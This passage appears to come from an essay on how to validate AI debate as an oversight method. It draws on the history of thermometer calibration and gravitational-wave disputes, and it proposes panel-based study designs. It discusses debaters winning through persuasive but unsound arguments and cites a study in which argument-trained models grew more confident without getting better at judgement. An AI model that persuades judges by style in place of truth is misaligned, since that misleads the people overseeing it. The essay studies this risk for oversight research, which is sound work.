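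Experts can also share an error. An experiment like this can't show whether debate leads weak judges towards the truth or only towards what experts believe, because the two match on most of the questions. Researchers could separate them with questions that specialists once got wrong and that later events or proofs have settled. They would need debaters and judges trained only on text from before the answer was known. Two such models could debate whether the exponent of matrix multiplication is 2, or how well AI systems would do on a mathematics test by 2024.

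The researchers should add as many questions that the specialists got right as questions they got wrong, so that a judge who always contradicts them scores only 50%. Debate can do better than the consensus if it moves judges towards the truth on both sets. If it instead moves them towards the specialists' answers on both, it mainly spreads accepted opinion, and a high score against a panel would be no reason to trust it further. This test would address the circularity objection more directly than any score on contested questions, but all its questions are factual, so researchers would still have to assume that the result extends to values.

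Researchers could sensibly limit that assumption by publishing the kinds of question on which a debate procedure has passed its tests, and treating its verdicts on other kinds as unconfirmed. They would not need to know the right answer to a question to see that it lies outside the tested range. Newton's mechanics, for example, is accurate at everyday speeds and wrong near the speed of light. Well before Einstein developed a better theory, physicists could have said at which speeds they had tested Newton's.

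### How thermometers improved without a standard

Scientists faced a similar circularity in developing thermometers, as the philosopher Hasok Chang describes in his book *Inventing Temperature* (2004). A liquid thermometer works because the liquid expands as it warms, but checking whether it expands evenly requires measuring the temperature. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that choosing the right substance seemed to require the scale the substance was meant to provide. NYU's lecture notes on Chang's book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, quote his remark that circularity appears in measurement "with utmost and unequivocal clarity".

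Three thermometers, one of them mercury, illustrate the problem. Their makers marked each one 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, and divided the space between evenly. The figures below, which NYU's notes take from the book, show what the other two read when the mercury one reaches a given mark.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
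| 100 | 100 | 100 |

At most one of them can be correct in the middle of the scale, and we can't tell which from their agreement at the two ends. Similarly, a panel that does well on easy questions with known answers could still be wrong on contested ones.

In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault made progress by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, without first deciding which liquid was right. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, whereas air thermometers filled to different pressures agreed closely. This was a reason to prefer air, but it didn't prove that air expands evenly, and his tests went up to only about 340°C, according to NYU's notes. Researchers run the same kind of test when they check whether two panels of the same type give the same answers. The test can rule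 out a bad panel, but it can't show that a consistent one is right.

Chang calls the longer process "epistemic iteration". People begin from an imperfect position and use what they learn to correct it, as The HPS Podcast summarises the idea in an interview with him. In the 1850s James Joule and William Thomson used ordinary thermometers to measure how real gases differ from the theoretical ideal gas, then used the results to correct gas thermometers.

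Researchers could use panels and debates to correct each other in a similar way. When a debate's verdict differed from the panel's, they would look for the reason. They might find that the panel had misread the question, or that the judge had believed a false claim about traffic in Stockholm. To fix the fault, they would run the next round with a better briefing or better rules for the debaters.

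Even so, agreement between imperfect standards can be evidence in their favor. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics used other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool or measuring how much air expanded. Chang, quoted in NYU's notes, says these methods were as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and "their main strength was in their agreement with each other". That agreement mattered because the methods relied on different physical processes, which were unlikely to produce the same errors. Specialists, citizens and a reflection group have often read the same arguments and grown up in the same society, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among those instruments.

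Philosophers disagree about how much such a process can establish. If people justify each measurement by its fit with others, they might end up with a consistent system but learn little about the world. In *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, Isaac argues that successful measurement provides limited but true knowledge of "fixed points", stable facts that don't depend on anyone's interests. For example, ice melts whatever people believe about temperature. In ethics, the nearest equivalents are judgements that almost everyone shares, such as that a hospital shouldn't sell its last ventilator to the highest bidder. These judgements are useful starting points, but they can be wrong even when a whole society agrees on them.

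*Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* identifies another limit by comparing temperature with quality of life. Scientists could standardise what "temperature" means, but nobody can standardise what "quality of life" means, so people who keep refining a questionnaire about it may never settle on a single scale. "Better for the city" is at least as open to interpretation. Mutual correction should work well for the traffic forecast in the congestion debate and much less well for the question of what residents owe one another.

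### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins drew a less hopeful lesson from a dispute in physics. From 1969 onwards, Joseph Weber reported that large aluminium bars in his laboratory had detected gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing. To judge whose detector was good, physicists needed to know whether waves as strong as Weber reported were reaching the Earth, but they needed a good detector to find that out. Collins called this the experimenters' regress. He thought physicists escaped it partly through persuasion and reputation, because the experiments alone could not settle the matter.

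The obvious remedy was for physicists to calibrate the bar detector by sending in a pulse of known energy and checking whether it registered. Collins pointed out that this helps only if the pulse is similar enough to a gravitational wave. Mixing questions with known answers into a panel study is also calibration, and it helps only if those questions are similar enough to the contested ones.

Scoring debates against a panel could lead to a similar stalemate. If the verdicts often disagree with the panel, a supporter of debate can say that the debates reached better answers than the panel did. If they nearly always agree, a critic can say that both share the same errors. Either may be right, but we can't tell from the score.

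The philosopher Allan Franklin replied to Collins that physicists had ordinary good reasons for rejecting Weber's results. For instance, Weber had reported simultaneous signals in his own detector and another laboratory's, but because of a mix-up over clocks, the recordings were more than four hours apart. Physicists could see that something was wrong without knowing whether gravitational waves existed. Researchers can likewise find some faults in a panel or a debate without knowing the right answer, such as a judge who changes sides when the debaters swap places.

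Physicists eventually got a more decisive test in 2015, when far more sensitive detectors registered gravitational waves. Researchers can't expect a similar instrument to settle disputes about value, but they can at least prevent after-the-fact excuses by writing down in advance what each result would mean. They could commit to dropping a debate procedure if judges who use it match the panel less often than judges working alone, unless outside reviewers find errors in the panel's answers to a preset share of the disputed questions.

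### Letting the panel read the debate

A debate may contain a good argument that the panel never considered. If that argument leads the judge to the right verdict and the panel is wrong, the score still counts against the debate. This is one reason a perfect procedure can't score above the panel's accuracy. Researchers could learn from such cases by having the panel answer twice. Members would first answer without seeing the debate, giving their reasons and confidence. They would then read the transcript, without learning the judge's verdict, and could revise their answers. The forecasters in the COVID-19 study also worked without access to message boards or the group's forecasts for the first four days. Several debate experiments have recorded judges' answers before and after a debate, but none appears to have done so with a reference panel.

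Suppose that on 70 of 100 questions, the debate verdicts match the answers a panel gave before reading the debates. After reading the debates, the panel changes 12 of its other 30 answers to match the verdicts and keeps the rest, so agreement rises to 82%. We can't tell from these scores whether the panel corrected 12 mistakes, in which case the first score understated debate's accuracy, or was misled by clever arguments, in which case the second score overstates it.

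Some evidence suggests that arguments can become more convincing to a judge without leading to better moral judgement. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Google model on 156 dilemmas taken from classic novels. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments and compared them in pairs, and the training rewarded the arguments that won. Before training, the model was already reasonably good at judging what people find convincing. In the pairs where it preferred the same argument regardless of the order in which the two were presented, it chose the one that human raters preferred 78.5% of the time.

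| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever is telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and more consistent. It used "must" and "should" more often, and "because" and "though" less often. But it became slightly worse at identifying the moral of a fable, the only one of these tests with a clear right answer. A panel reading a debate between models trained to win might see the same confident style. The parallel is limited because this was one small model judging itself, with no opponent and no human panel.

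Researchers can include questions with known answers to estimate how easily a panel is misled. Suppose the panel gets 30 of 40 such questions right before reading the debates. Afterward, it corrects 6 of its 10 mistakes but abandons 3 of its 30 right answers, so two-thirds of its changes are improvements. That share can't simply be applied to the panel's 12 switches on the contested questions, because it depends on how often the panel was wrong to begin with. If the panel had started with 20 right answers and corrected and abandoned answers at the same rates, 86% of its changes would have been improvements. Nobody knows how many of the contested questions the panel initially got right, so a smaller version of the circularity problem remains.

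Comparison groups would help show why panel members change their answers. One group could get the same extra time but no debate, because people often correct their own mistakes on a second look. Another could read a plain list of the claims and evidence from the debate, written by someone who doesn't know which side won. If members switch after reading the full transcript but not the list, the style of the arguments probably persuaded them. If they switch just as often after reading the list, the content probably did, although it could still be misleading. A third group could read the debate with the order of the speakers reversed, since having the last word can be an advantage.

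The blind answers should remain the main answer key, because they are the only ones the debate could not have influenced. The revised answers are most useful for showing where the blind ones may be wrong. For each of the 12 switches, researchers could give the reason for the change to a fresh panel that has seen neither the debate nor the first panel's votes, and ask whether it is a good reason. The fresh panel would probably be convinced if the reason was that a member had missed a study of bus times. Researchers should also avoid training debaters to get a panel to revise its answers, since that would reward persuasive arguments even when they are unsound.
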